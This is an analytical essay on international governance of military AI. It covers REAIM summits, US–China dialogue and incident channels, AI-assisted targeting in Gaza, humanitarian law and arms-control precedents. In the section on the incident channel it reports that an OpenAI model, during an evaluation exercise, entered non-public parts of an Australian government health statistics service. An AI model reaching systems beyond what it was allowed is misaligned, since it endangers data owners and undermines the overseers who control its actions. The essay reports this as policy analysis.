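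Israel is another hard case. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds checking each target an AI system recommended in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the account. If it is accurate, those officers did roughly what the declaration's clause on automation bias warns against. But the declaration gives other endorsers no procedure for asking Israel about it. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, by contrast, each navy could bring its complaints to a yearly review.

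A political declaration has no withdrawal clause because a government that has lost interest can stop sending officials to meetings and leave its name on the list of endorsers. The United States still favours non-binding documents, and asked for one on autonomous weapons in a working paper in Geneva in November 2026. It is less clear whether it still wants to follow its earlier one.

### REAIM

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to bring in governments that would not join an American initiative, and at first the summits succeeded.

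| Summit | What the document asked for | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | National strategies and principles for responsible military AI | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More specific practices, including human control in nuclear decisions | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles on human responsibility, chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training | 35 of the 85 states present | No | No |

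Russia signed none of these. The hosts did not invite it to the summit in The Hague, held a year after it invaded Ukraine, so its absence there was not a refusal. Israel attended that summit and declined to sign, but it later endorsed the American declaration, so it evidently did not object to voluntary texts as such.

The documents became more specific as the summits went on, and first China and then the United States stopped signing them. The added detail could explain why China, which signed a general text in 2023, refused a more detailed one nineteen months later, when neither it nor the United States had changed leaders. It explains the American refusal less well, because the Biden administration signed the detailed text of 2024, including its nuclear clause, before the Trump administration declined the text of 2026. The change of government explains that refusal at least as well as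 the change of wording. Delegates in A Coruña also blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies, which had made some smaller governments reluctant to sign anything.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear handicapping themselves against adversaries who ignore them. A government could sign a voluntary agreement that has no penalties and carry on as before, so this fear makes sense only if signing has some effect at home, for instance because a ministry's lawyers would cite the document or a parliament would ask about it. A voluntary text may therefore constrain governments more where lawyers and parliaments have that kind of power.

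Support has lasted better outside the great powers. Britain endorsed the first document under a Conservative government and the next two under Labour. South Korea endorsed the third after its opposition won the presidency. In states like these, a voluntary commitment can survive a change of government, probably because officials in the same ministries keep working on it and neither party has much reason to object.

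The REAIM summits have mostly led to more discussion, including regional consultations, an expert commission and a UN resolution. No public evidence shows that an army delayed fielding a system, tested it longer or used it differently because of a REAIM document. There may still have been effects that outsiders could not detect, for example if a procurement officer added a test after reading the Seoul text.

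### Informal exchanges at the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which in December 2024 adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain generally. The resolution set no limits and mainly asked states for their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Russia's vote is informative because the resolution was clearly not a treaty and Russia had not been excluded from the discussions.

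The resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. These can cover more than the CCW, taking up decision-support systems, logistics and planning software as well as autonomous weapons. Unlike REAIM, they are open to every UN member without an invitation from the hosts. But governments came to exchange views, not to negotiate, so the exchanges produced no commitments. Such meetings don't reduce risk by themselves, though they can make a later agreement easier by revealing what different governments mean by the same words.

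### Human control over nuclear weapons

The agreement between Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024 was narrower than any of these documents. Both governments announced in nearly the same words that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. Getting China's leader to endorse the principle was therefore a diplomatic gain, and it is the clearest case in which informal talks between rivals produced a new commitment on military AI.

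The Lima statement covers only the nuclear decision itself and leaves out the machine-written warnings and advice that a leader may rely on to make it. The American position of 2022 and the clause that the State Department dropped from its declaration were broader, covering actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out.

In December 2024 the United States put a related principle into its annual defence act, making it American policy that AI should not compromise the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Congress takes months to draft such an act, so the timing does not show that the Lima summit led to the provision. The provision is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition with a penalty. It is still harder to discard than what a president told Xi at a summit, which a successor can disregard,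 because only Congress can repeal the provision. China has published no comparable law.

The statement probably changed nobody's conduct, because neither government seems to have planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and outsiders could not check compliance anyway. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of understandings, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), that did not repeat the nuclear commitment.

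### The September 2026 texts

That visit did produce the first agreed steps on AI between the two governments since Biden left office. The governments had little earlier progress to build on. The AI talks that Biden and Xi agreed to in 2023 lapsed after officials met once, in May 2024. The trade boards that Trump and Xi set up in Beijing in May 2026 did not cover AI or military technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. In September, however, the teams preparing Xi's visit discussed AI during trade talks, as China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

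The leaders signed no joint document on AI. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
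| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The American and Chinese texts match closely enough that officials must have worked on them together. The most obvious difference is the name of the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it super intelligence ("SI"). The Chinese text does not mention this. The name may only be a courtesy to Trump, who prefers it, but it could later affect what the channel covers. A patrol boat with simple navigation software would be covered if "SI" is just a new word for AI, but not if officials come to use the term for only the most advanced models.

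The difference in dates is smaller. An October meeting would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the two governments apparently counted the September talks as the first, which suggests a low threshold for what counts as a session of the dialogue.

Neither text commits either side to do anything with its weapons, such as limit a system, conduct a test or follow a rule for encounters. Soon afterwards, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supported dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Supporters of informal measures might welcome that limit because it keeps the subject narrow. It also means that at least one senior American official does not see the dialogue as a first step towards anything larger.

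### Does the channel work?

There is no public sign that the direct US-China channel for AI incidents is operating. On 26 September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give. Six weeks later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" a direct channel, according to a paraphrase by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had still not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

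Secrecy could explain some of this, since a channel could be working without having been announced. But the basic terms of the 1963 hotline were public from the day of signing, including the cities its cable passed through. A channel also helps prevent misreading partly because each side's officers know that it exists and what it is for, so governments gain little by hiding the threshold for using it.

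Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. This is a reasonable place to start, because a government can learn about its own failures first. An incident that OpenAI disclosed, which EconoTimes also reports, suggests what might qualify. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese military network instead, Chinese officers would have seen an intrusion from the United States and could not have known that no American official had ordered it.

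A call would help in that case only if the company told the US government quickly, the government knew whom to call, and the person who answered believed the explanation. The September texts do not settle any of these points. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond. A technical failure could therefore still look like an attack. Designs for such a mechanism already exist, including Godek and Elmgren's, so the delay is not due to a lack of proposals.

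It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met in November. By mid-November, neither government had announced a date. Bessent expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's summary mentioned neither topic. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials may count that as the promised exchange. No public report describes a separate session with an agenda and technical staff, the format most proposals for such a dialogue describe.

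### The military memorandum

The September promise most relevant to accidents between armed forces does not mention AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's list, the two militaries promised to sign "as soon as possible" a memorandum on how to prevent crises and communicate during them. If an American drone boat struck a Chinese frigate, officers would probably turn to the memorandum before a channel that a treasury secretary had negotiated.

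The U.S. and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia led the American delegation, and a senior colonel led the Chinese one. They agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels, according to the Pentagon announcement reported in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The announcement does not mention a memorandum. The meeting was annual, so it would probably have taken place anyway.

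On 15 November the *South China Morning Post* reported that US and Chinese negotiators hoped to finish a memorandum on preventing military incidents before the Shenzhen summit, but that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing them down. A Russian magazine relayed the report (Церковный, 2026, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*). No signing has been reported since. If the account is right, the hesitation was at least partly American, which complicates the usual view that China withholds military contacts as a bargaining chip.

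### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a principle for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him putting it in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
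- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first of these promises would cover every decision to fire, including a drone's choice of a single soldier, and would be one of the broadest restrictions on autonomous weapons that any great power has accepted. The third would allow an officer to order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, because a human was involved at the start. The first and third also require only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than being in control and would include a person who presses a button every few seconds.

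None of this appears in a text that both sides have accepted. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control". The Chinese phrase is consistent with Bessent's report, but it is general enough to allow almost any weapon that involves a human operator. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

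In Lima in 2024, the American and Chinese governments agreed on one narrow sentence, and both published it. In 2026, by contrast, the US treasury secretary described a much wider commitment on television, in three versions, and China has not confirmed any of them. An American officer who wanted to know what Trump had promised, or a Chinese officer who wanted to complain about a breach, would have to choose among the three versions.

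Bessent's report may still matter, because a government that has publicly claimed credit for a principle is easier to criticize if it ignores that principle. The report could also lead to a written text. Until a text exists, there is nothing to implement, and it is too early to look for effects on either military.

### Refusing even voluntary texts

The United States refused the voluntary document of 2026, China refused those of 2024 and 2026, and Russia voted against a UN resolution that asked states for little more than their opinions. This record counts against the view that informal instruments would succeed where a treaty cannot. Much of the case against a treaty is that the United States and Russia will not accept binding law, so advocates of informal measures propose something those states might accept. But if legal force were the main obstacle, these governments should have joined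 once it was removed.

Their reasons probably differ. Russia opposes most international discussion of limits on its weapons, whatever the form. China has objected to some texts and accepted others, and may dislike endorsing documents that American allies have drafted. The Trump administration distrusts multilateral governance of AI in general, as Kratsios's remarks show. Making an agreement non-binding does not address any of these objections.

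The refusals can also be read more favourably. As with Brekelmans's dilemma, a government has little reason to refuse a text that it expects to be meaningless. Great powers read these documents closely and decline some of them, which suggests that they expect breaking even a political promise to harm them. This would support Guzman and Meyer's view that informal commitments put some reputation at stake, though less than treaties do. It is little comfort to advocates, however, because it means that governments are less likely to sign a voluntary text the more it might restrain them, as with treaties.

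The figures from the summits fit this, but there are only three, and the American administration changed between the second and the third. The next American government may return to REAIM, as successive governments have reversed policy on landmines. A return would make it clearer how much of the 2026 refusal was about the text, and would also confirm that American support for such documents lasts about as long as a presidency.

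### How much the bilateral steps count

The United States and China made progress when they dealt with each other directly, much as Ruhl had advised. Between September and November 2026 they agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and a memorandum, and perhaps on a principle about human involvement. During the same three months, the CCW met for a week and could not agree on the word "negotiate".

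On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Xiao had advised against this kind of restriction just before a meeting. The presidents still met three days later, with AI on the agenda. In 2022, by comparison, China cancelled military maritime talks over one politician's visit to Taiwan. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship "more durable and institutionalized" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026).

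Still, the documents that the great powers refused concern how armed forces should build, test and use AI, whereas the bilateral steps they accepted concern only dialogue. A government gives up nothing by joining a dialogue, so acceptance shows only that it does not object to talking. The evidence so far supports hotlines and incident channels between rivals, which are one part of the informal approach. It gives much less support to voluntary standards of conduct, the part that would have to substitute for a treaty.

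The 2024 nuclear statement is an exception because it set a limit that two rivals accepted, but they gave up almost nothing by accepting it. The human-involvement principle from Shenzhen would be a more demanding exception if the two governments put Bessent's first version of it in writing. Both militaries are building weapons that this version would restrict, which may be why the written accounts are so general.

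Bilateral progress also leaves most of the world's rivalries unaddressed. Russia and the United States have made no comparable agreement on AI, and India has none with China or Pakistan. No part of the US–China arrangement has yet faced a change of leader. The Biden administration's talks with China did not survive one, and the current talks depend heavily on personal relations between Trump and Xi and on a trade truce that the two leaders extended by only two months in September.

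The two presidents are next due to meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. A signed military memorandum would be the first of these steps that officers could use after a collision at sea. The two governments are unlikely to finish it once relations have soured if they cannot do so while their presidents are meeting every few weeks and speaking warmly of each other.

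## Civilian protection, accountability and the effect on future law

If the United States and China signed their military memorandum and staffed the incident channel, their officers would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But people living in a war zone would gain little, because the two governments could keep each other fully informed while both used AI to choose targets in towns. Humanitarian organisations also object that a political promise gives victims no claim against anyone, and that talks among a few powers leave out the countries where armies use these weapons.

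### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

The most detailed public account of AI-supported targeting comes from the *+972* investigation of April 2024, which relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A check of several hundred names early in the war reportedly found that about 10% were errors, and the army then approved the system for wide use. The officers said that in the first weeks, the rules allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

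If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. At 20 seconds a name, the time some officers reported, one person could have checked the entire list in about 206 hours. These figures are illustrations, not death counts, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot confirm their figures.

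If the account is right, more testing alone would not have protected these civilians, because the army had already measured the error rate and accepted it. Testing can measure how often a system is wrong, but somebody still has to decide what error rate is acceptable. Hotlines and notifications would have been irrelevant, because the danger to civilians did not come from either side misreading the other.

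Defenders of risk reduction can reply that a war between great powers would kill far more civilians than any targeting system has, so preventing one also protects them. That is a good reason to want the measures, but preventing a future war does not help people in one that has already started.

Some risk-reduction measures work inside a single military and can protect civilians directly. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, sent in April 2025, lists many of them for decision-support systems. The ICRC says developers should build screens that let users challenge a recommendation without overloading them with information. They should test the software against realistic civilian behaviour and enemy deception, and test it again when reviews of real attacks show poor results. Armies should use it only for tasks on which they have tested it.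 The ICRC also says such software could reduce harm, for example by alerting troops to civilians nearby or recognising the emblems that mark hospitals. It wants these systems kept out of nuclear command altogether, as do many specialists in strategic risk.

Gaza is also an awkward example for supporters of a treaty. According to the officers, a human approved each target, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered Lavender. The ICRC, the leading humanitarian advocate of a treaty, demands binding law for autonomous weapons, but says that measures for other military AI could include legal instruments, operational guidance or policy. For decision-support systems, it has so far offered recommendations that armies could adopt without a treaty.

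### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, limit harm to civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

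ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) explains how these rules apply to a weapon that picks its own targets. The commander does not know what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Before activating the weapon, the commander must therefore be satisfied that any strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This is fairly easy for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, but may be impossible for a drone that circles a town for six hours looking for trucks of a certain shape.

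The type of target also matters. A warship is a military objective by nature, but many other objects become targets only through their use. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that recognises buses cannot distinguish a bus carrying soldiers from one carrying civilians.

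In the ICRC's view, a weapon's speed does not excuse a commander's failure to take precautions. If another weapon would let a person stop the attack in time, the commander may have to use it instead. States that belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. The ICRC wants them to repeat the review whenever a software change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets, including changes the system learns by itself.

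Russia argues that existing law is enough. At the November conference, it maintained that this law already governs autonomous technologies, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC partly agrees, as it thinks a rigorous legal review should already lead an army to adopt many of the limits the ICRC recommends. But each state reviews its own weapons, and states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous ones. Two armies can therefore both claim to obey the law even if only one keeps its drones away from towns.

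The ICRC wants new rules to settle such disagreements, and in places to go further than existing law. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that its representative Laurent Gisel limited the proposed ban to autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The ICRC objects to weapons that target people because a person's legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would reliably avoid attacking such soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons.

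The draft before the experts in August 2026 contained no ban on targeting people and no longer included a clause limiting autonomous attacks to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the clause but still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. It was evidently willing to start from an incomplete text if that text would lead to law.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

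If an AI system helps to kill civilians unlawfully, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame the others. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, calls this an accountability gap that would make justice hard to secure, especially for victims. WILPF is the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, an anti-war organization.

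The accountability gap is smaller for governments than for individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever equipment they use, and owes compensation for their violations of the law of war. Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent, or at least conscious disregard of the risk, and an officer who sincerely trusted a machine's recommendation may have had neither.

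Victims also struggle to obtain compensation when no AI is involved. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and it killed dozens of civilians. Germany was a party to every relevant treaty, but its Federal Court of Justice dismissed relatives' claims in 2016, holding that international law gave individuals no right to sue and that German liability law did not cover combat abroad. The only money families had received, $5,000 each, was a voluntary payment rather than one required by law.

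A treaty helps victims only if it includes provisions for them. Negotiators could require members to investigate suspicious attacks, keep records and pay compensation. They could also make it an offence to approve targets without checking them, which would cover careless officers whom present criminal law may miss. The 1996 protocol on mines does not go that far. It requires members to punish people who break its rules and "wilfully" kill civilians. A protocol on autonomous weapons that copied this wording would leave much of that gap in criminal law.

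Informal commitments can create some accountability inside an army. A defence ministry that endorses a declaration may turn part of it into standing orders, and soldiers can face punishment for disobeying those orders even without a treaty. If an order requires an officer to look at two independent sources before approving a target, investigators can check whether the officer did so. But the ministry can withdraw the order, keep the investigation secret or decide not to investigate. Outsiders have no formal right to object, and the victims may never learn that the order existed.

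Civilian AI law does not fill the gap either. As Pearson points out in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, the European Union's AI Act explicitly exempts national security and defence.

### Countries and groups outside the talks

Acheson's submission is one of many to the United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), which summarises states' views and catalogues proposals. Acheson argues that countries of the global South generally do not develop military AI systems but are already becoming the places where others test and use them. Acheson also argues that rich countries will use the technology against poor ones, and against their own poor through policing and border control. WILPF therefore wants to prohibit all military use of AI and considers governance, whether voluntary or binding, too weak given the profits and power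 involved.

That position avoids the problem of deciding which uses are acceptable, but very few governments support it. It would also rule out software that warns troops about civilians, which the ICRC wants armies to develop. Acheson's doubts about governance identify a weakness in both approaches, since the companies that sell these systems want more customers regardless of what diplomats discuss.

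Many states outside the major powers want a treaty instead. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for one at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September, and West African states called for a treaty in Freetown in April 2024. Some wealthy states, including Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, also belong to the group that sought a protocol in November 2026. According to Løvold, Pakistan told the conference that it faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

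This group may be smaller than campaigners suggest, because the 98 states in the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* include some that are only open to negotiating. Still, the group has far more states than any US–China channel. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", referring to AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons.

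Ruhl's strategy deliberately recommends small formats, so a state that expects a war to be fought on its territory is left out of the talks and cannot put its concerns on the agenda. Defenders of the informal approach can correctly reply that this exclusion comes from the small format rather than the lack of legal force. The UN's informal exchanges are open to every member, and a treaty between two powers would exclude other states as much as a hotline would.

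Armed groups and exporters are a problem for every approach. An armed group cannot join a treaty or attend a summit, though the basic rules of the law of war still bind it. The practical way to keep weapons from such groups is to control supply, but even binding law has a mixed record of doing this. Libya has been under a mandatory UN arms embargo since 2011, yet UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, designed to attack without a data link to an operator, had pursued retreating fighters there in 2020. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids members to export arms that they know would be used against civilians, but neither the United States nor Russia belongs to it, and its list of weapons does not mention software.

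A treaty could still influence exporters indirectly. If it barred a hundred governments from buying drones that select human targets, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to build drones that do not. A confidence-building measure between the United States and China would not create that incentive.

### How informal measures could prepare or delay a treaty

These gaps would matter less if informal measures led to binding law. They might do so by making a treaty easier to negotiate. Officials who exchange notices have to agree on what to call each system. Inspectors who visit a rival's exercises learn what they can check, and the hosts learn that they can allow a visit without exposing every secret. Ministries that already follow a rule have less to lose when it becomes law.

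Informal measures might instead delay a treaty by reducing the pressure for one. A government that has signed a declaration can tell its parliament that it is already dealing with the matter, and tell treaty supporters to wait and see whether the declaration works. Small foreign ministries have few experts, and summits take up time those experts could spend drafting a protocol. Meanwhile, armies keep buying the weapons, and the ICRC warns that patterns of development and use may become difficult to reverse.

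Both mechanisms are plausible and can operate at once. European arms control and the norms for state conduct in cyberspace offer a test of each.

### Europe from Helsinki to the 1990 treaty

The notifications and observer visits agreed at Helsinki in 1975 were voluntary, but over the next fifteen years the commitments became much stricter.

| Document | Legal status | Main commitment | What others could check |
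|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Not legally binding | 21 days' notice of exercises above 25,000 troops | Whatever the host allowed invited observers to see |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Not legally binding | 42 days' notice of exercises from 13,000 troops | Larger exercises, through observers, and up to three inspections a year that the host could not refuse |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Binding | Limits on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters | Numbers of weapons, through data exchanges and inspections |
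| Vienna Document, 1990, last revised in 2011 | Not legally binding | Yearly information on forces and budgets, and notice of exercises from 9,000 troops in the 2011 version | Declared units and exercises, through visits and inspections |

The Stockholm Document almost certainly helped prepare for the 1990 treaty in one respect. Talks on reducing forces in central Europe began in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without a treaty, partly because the two sides could not agree how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. The Stockholm Document allowed each side to inspect the other's military activities, and in August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Inspection on Soviet soil was already routine when negotiations on the 1990 treaty opened in March 1989, and the negotiators finished in about twenty months.

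Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to cut Soviet forces is an obvious alternative explanation for the treaty. The Stockholm talks made little progress before he decided to accept inspections in 1986, and in December 1988 he announced large cuts without waiting for a treaty. He might have signed one even if states had never announced their military exercises to each other. Although the earlier measures were not the reason the Soviet leadership wanted the treaty, they probably made it quicker to write and easier to verify.

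The Helsinki measures did not visibly delay formal arms control either, perhaps because governments never treated them as a replacement for it. Negotiations on force reductions continued throughout, though they went badly. In 1983, governments gave the Stockholm negotiators a mandate for militarily significant measures with adequate verification. Governments had therefore decided to go beyond the Helsinki measures before they knew what the next text would contain.

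The non-binding measures never became law. The treaty adopted the practice of inspection but applied it to the number of weapons instead, and the Vienna Document continued alongside it. Legal force did not make the treaty last longer. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. Russia also did not answer when Ukraine used the Vienna Document in February 2022 to ask about the troops gathering on Ukraine's border.

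### Cyber norms

In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states in cyberspace, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed their report on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that the United States later attributed to Russian military intelligence.

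UN members have since reaffirmed the norms several times, set up a directory of national contacts in 2024 to support them, and agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki process and has 57 members, adopted sixteen voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016, ranging from exchanges of doctrine to reports of software vulnerabilities. More than a decade after the eleven norms appeared, they are still voluntary, and no treaty governs how states may attack one another's networks in peacetime. The UN adopted a binding convention on cybercrime in 2024, but it concerns criminals and police cooperation.

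The norms did not necessarily delay a treaty. Russia had been asking for binding rules on information security since long before 2015, and the United States and its allies had resisted them because they feared such rules would help governments censor the internet. But the norms did give Western governments a convenient reply, that states should carry out what they had already agreed before negotiating anything new.

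Russia wants binding law for cyberspace but opposes it for autonomous weapons. Its position evidently depends on what a treaty would restrict, so years of practice with voluntary rules may not change it.

A second difference from Europe is that inspectors can count tanks and satellites can detect troop movements, but a state cannot count a rival's cyber weapons without entering its networks. Revealing a cyber weapon also usually makes it useless. Each side in Europe learned how to check the other through the measures that prepared the way for the 1990 treaty. Cyber measures have produced contacts and a shared vocabulary, but no comparable method of checking.

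### Applying the Vienna Document to AI

Military AI resembles both cases, because it is software that often runs in visible machines. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes focusing on the machines. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, reasons that when a neighbour sends an AI-guided drone along the border, a state cares more about why the drone is there than about how well its software works.

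The Vienna Document already contains procedures that states could use voluntarily for this purpose:

- They exchange defence plans each year, and could add their spending on military AI, the weapons that contain it and any new doctrine for using it.
- They discuss doctrine at a seminar for senior officers and officials, which could take up the same information.
- They have contact points for explaining hazardous military incidents, which could also handle a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace. A shared record could list the place, the type of system and what went wrong.
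- They demonstrate major new weapons to one another, and could show how an armoured vehicle plans its route without revealing the software behind it.

Miotto does not expect members to amend the document while Russia's war against Ukraine continues. OSCE bodies discussed whether to update it for AI from 2019 to 2021 but have not discussed this recently. Miotto also does not expect rivals to reveal flaws in their systems. Research on cyber measures suggests that hostile states will exchange doctrines and organisation charts but will not let each other observe exercises.

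The plan is realistic about secrecy, but it covers only the kinds of equipment that the Vienna Document covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft. That excludes warships and nuclear command, where the strategic risks are highest. A demonstration also shows only what the host wants visitors to see, and a vehicle that plans its route well on a test range may still choose the wrong target. Budget figures will be hard to interpret, since the same computers may be used for both logistics and targeting.

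Miotto's measures would nonetheless produce a common list of systems that contain AI and a record of how they fail, both of which a later treaty could use. If the record covered harm to civilians as well as border crossings, it would be useful to both the ICRC and generals. This would need only a small extension, because Miotto's examples of what to record already include misidentified targets.

### How to tell preparation from delay

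The passage of time does not settle whether risk-reduction measures are a distraction from formal regulation. In 1983, a critic could reasonably have said this of the measures agreed at Helsinki eight years earlier. The differences between the European and cyber cases suggest better evidence.

| Evidence | Europe, 1975–1990 | Cyberspace since 2015 | Military AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
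| Commitments become stricter | Yes, at each stage | Hardly: the same eleven norms | On paper, while the great powers stopped signing |
| States learn to check one another | Yes, from 1986 | Very little | Not yet |
| Talks on binding limits continue alongside | Yes, from 1973 | No negotiations on state attacks | Yes, but with the legal form undecided |
| States field the technology faster than they agree on limits | Less relevant, because the arsenals already existed | Yes | Yes |

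On this evidence, military AI is closer to the cyber case. The main exception is the work in Geneva, which has a date for its report and must produce a recommendation on legal form.

Voting figures give little sign that signing voluntary texts makes states complacent and less willing to negotiate. In October 2026, only two of the 58 states that had endorsed the Political Declaration, the United States and Israel, voted against moving to negotiations. More than half of the 58 must have voted yes, even if endorsers accounted for as many of the abstentions and absences as possible. But the resolution did not specify a treaty, and states that sign one document on responsible AI may simply be more inclined to sign others. The vote is evidence against a general effect on endorsers, but it provides little evidence about the few governments that can block consensus.

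The arguments those governments make in the Geneva talks in 2027 and 2028 will be more informative than another vote. If the United States reports that its experience with testing rules or incident notices has shown which limits are workable, the informal measures will have helped prepare for a protocol. If it cites those measures as a reason to avoid a protocol, they will have helped to delay one. Historians could later check internal records to see whether officials had wanted a treaty in the first place. Without those records, a government that would have refused anyway can appear to have refused because of the informal measures.

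### Combining prohibitions, limits and risk reduction

Most supporters of a treaty want what ICRC (2026) calls a "two-tier" approach. States would adopt the ICRC's two prohibitions and restrict all other autonomous weapons. These restrictions would limit the types of target, the area and length of the operation, and the number of strikes. Forces could use the weapons only where no civilians were present, and only under the supervision of a person able to switch the weapons off.

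These rules would protect civilians well, but they would do little to prevent a war between great powers. Attacks on warships, radars and missiles endanger civilians the least, yet they are among the most dangerous strategically. An autonomous boat that attacks only warships, far from any civilian, for two hours and under an officer's supervision, could satisfy all of the ICRC's restrictions. If it misidentified a Chinese or American destroyer during a crisis, it could still start the kind of war that Ruhl wants to prevent.

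A combined approach would therefore keep the ICRC's two tiers and add measures between rival states. Navies would agree on how their uncrewed craft behave near one another and how to explain an accident, and nuclear powers would keep humans in control of launch decisions. Decision-support systems need further rules, and the ICRC's recommendations on testing, training and legal review could serve as national policy now and as a draft for binding standards later.

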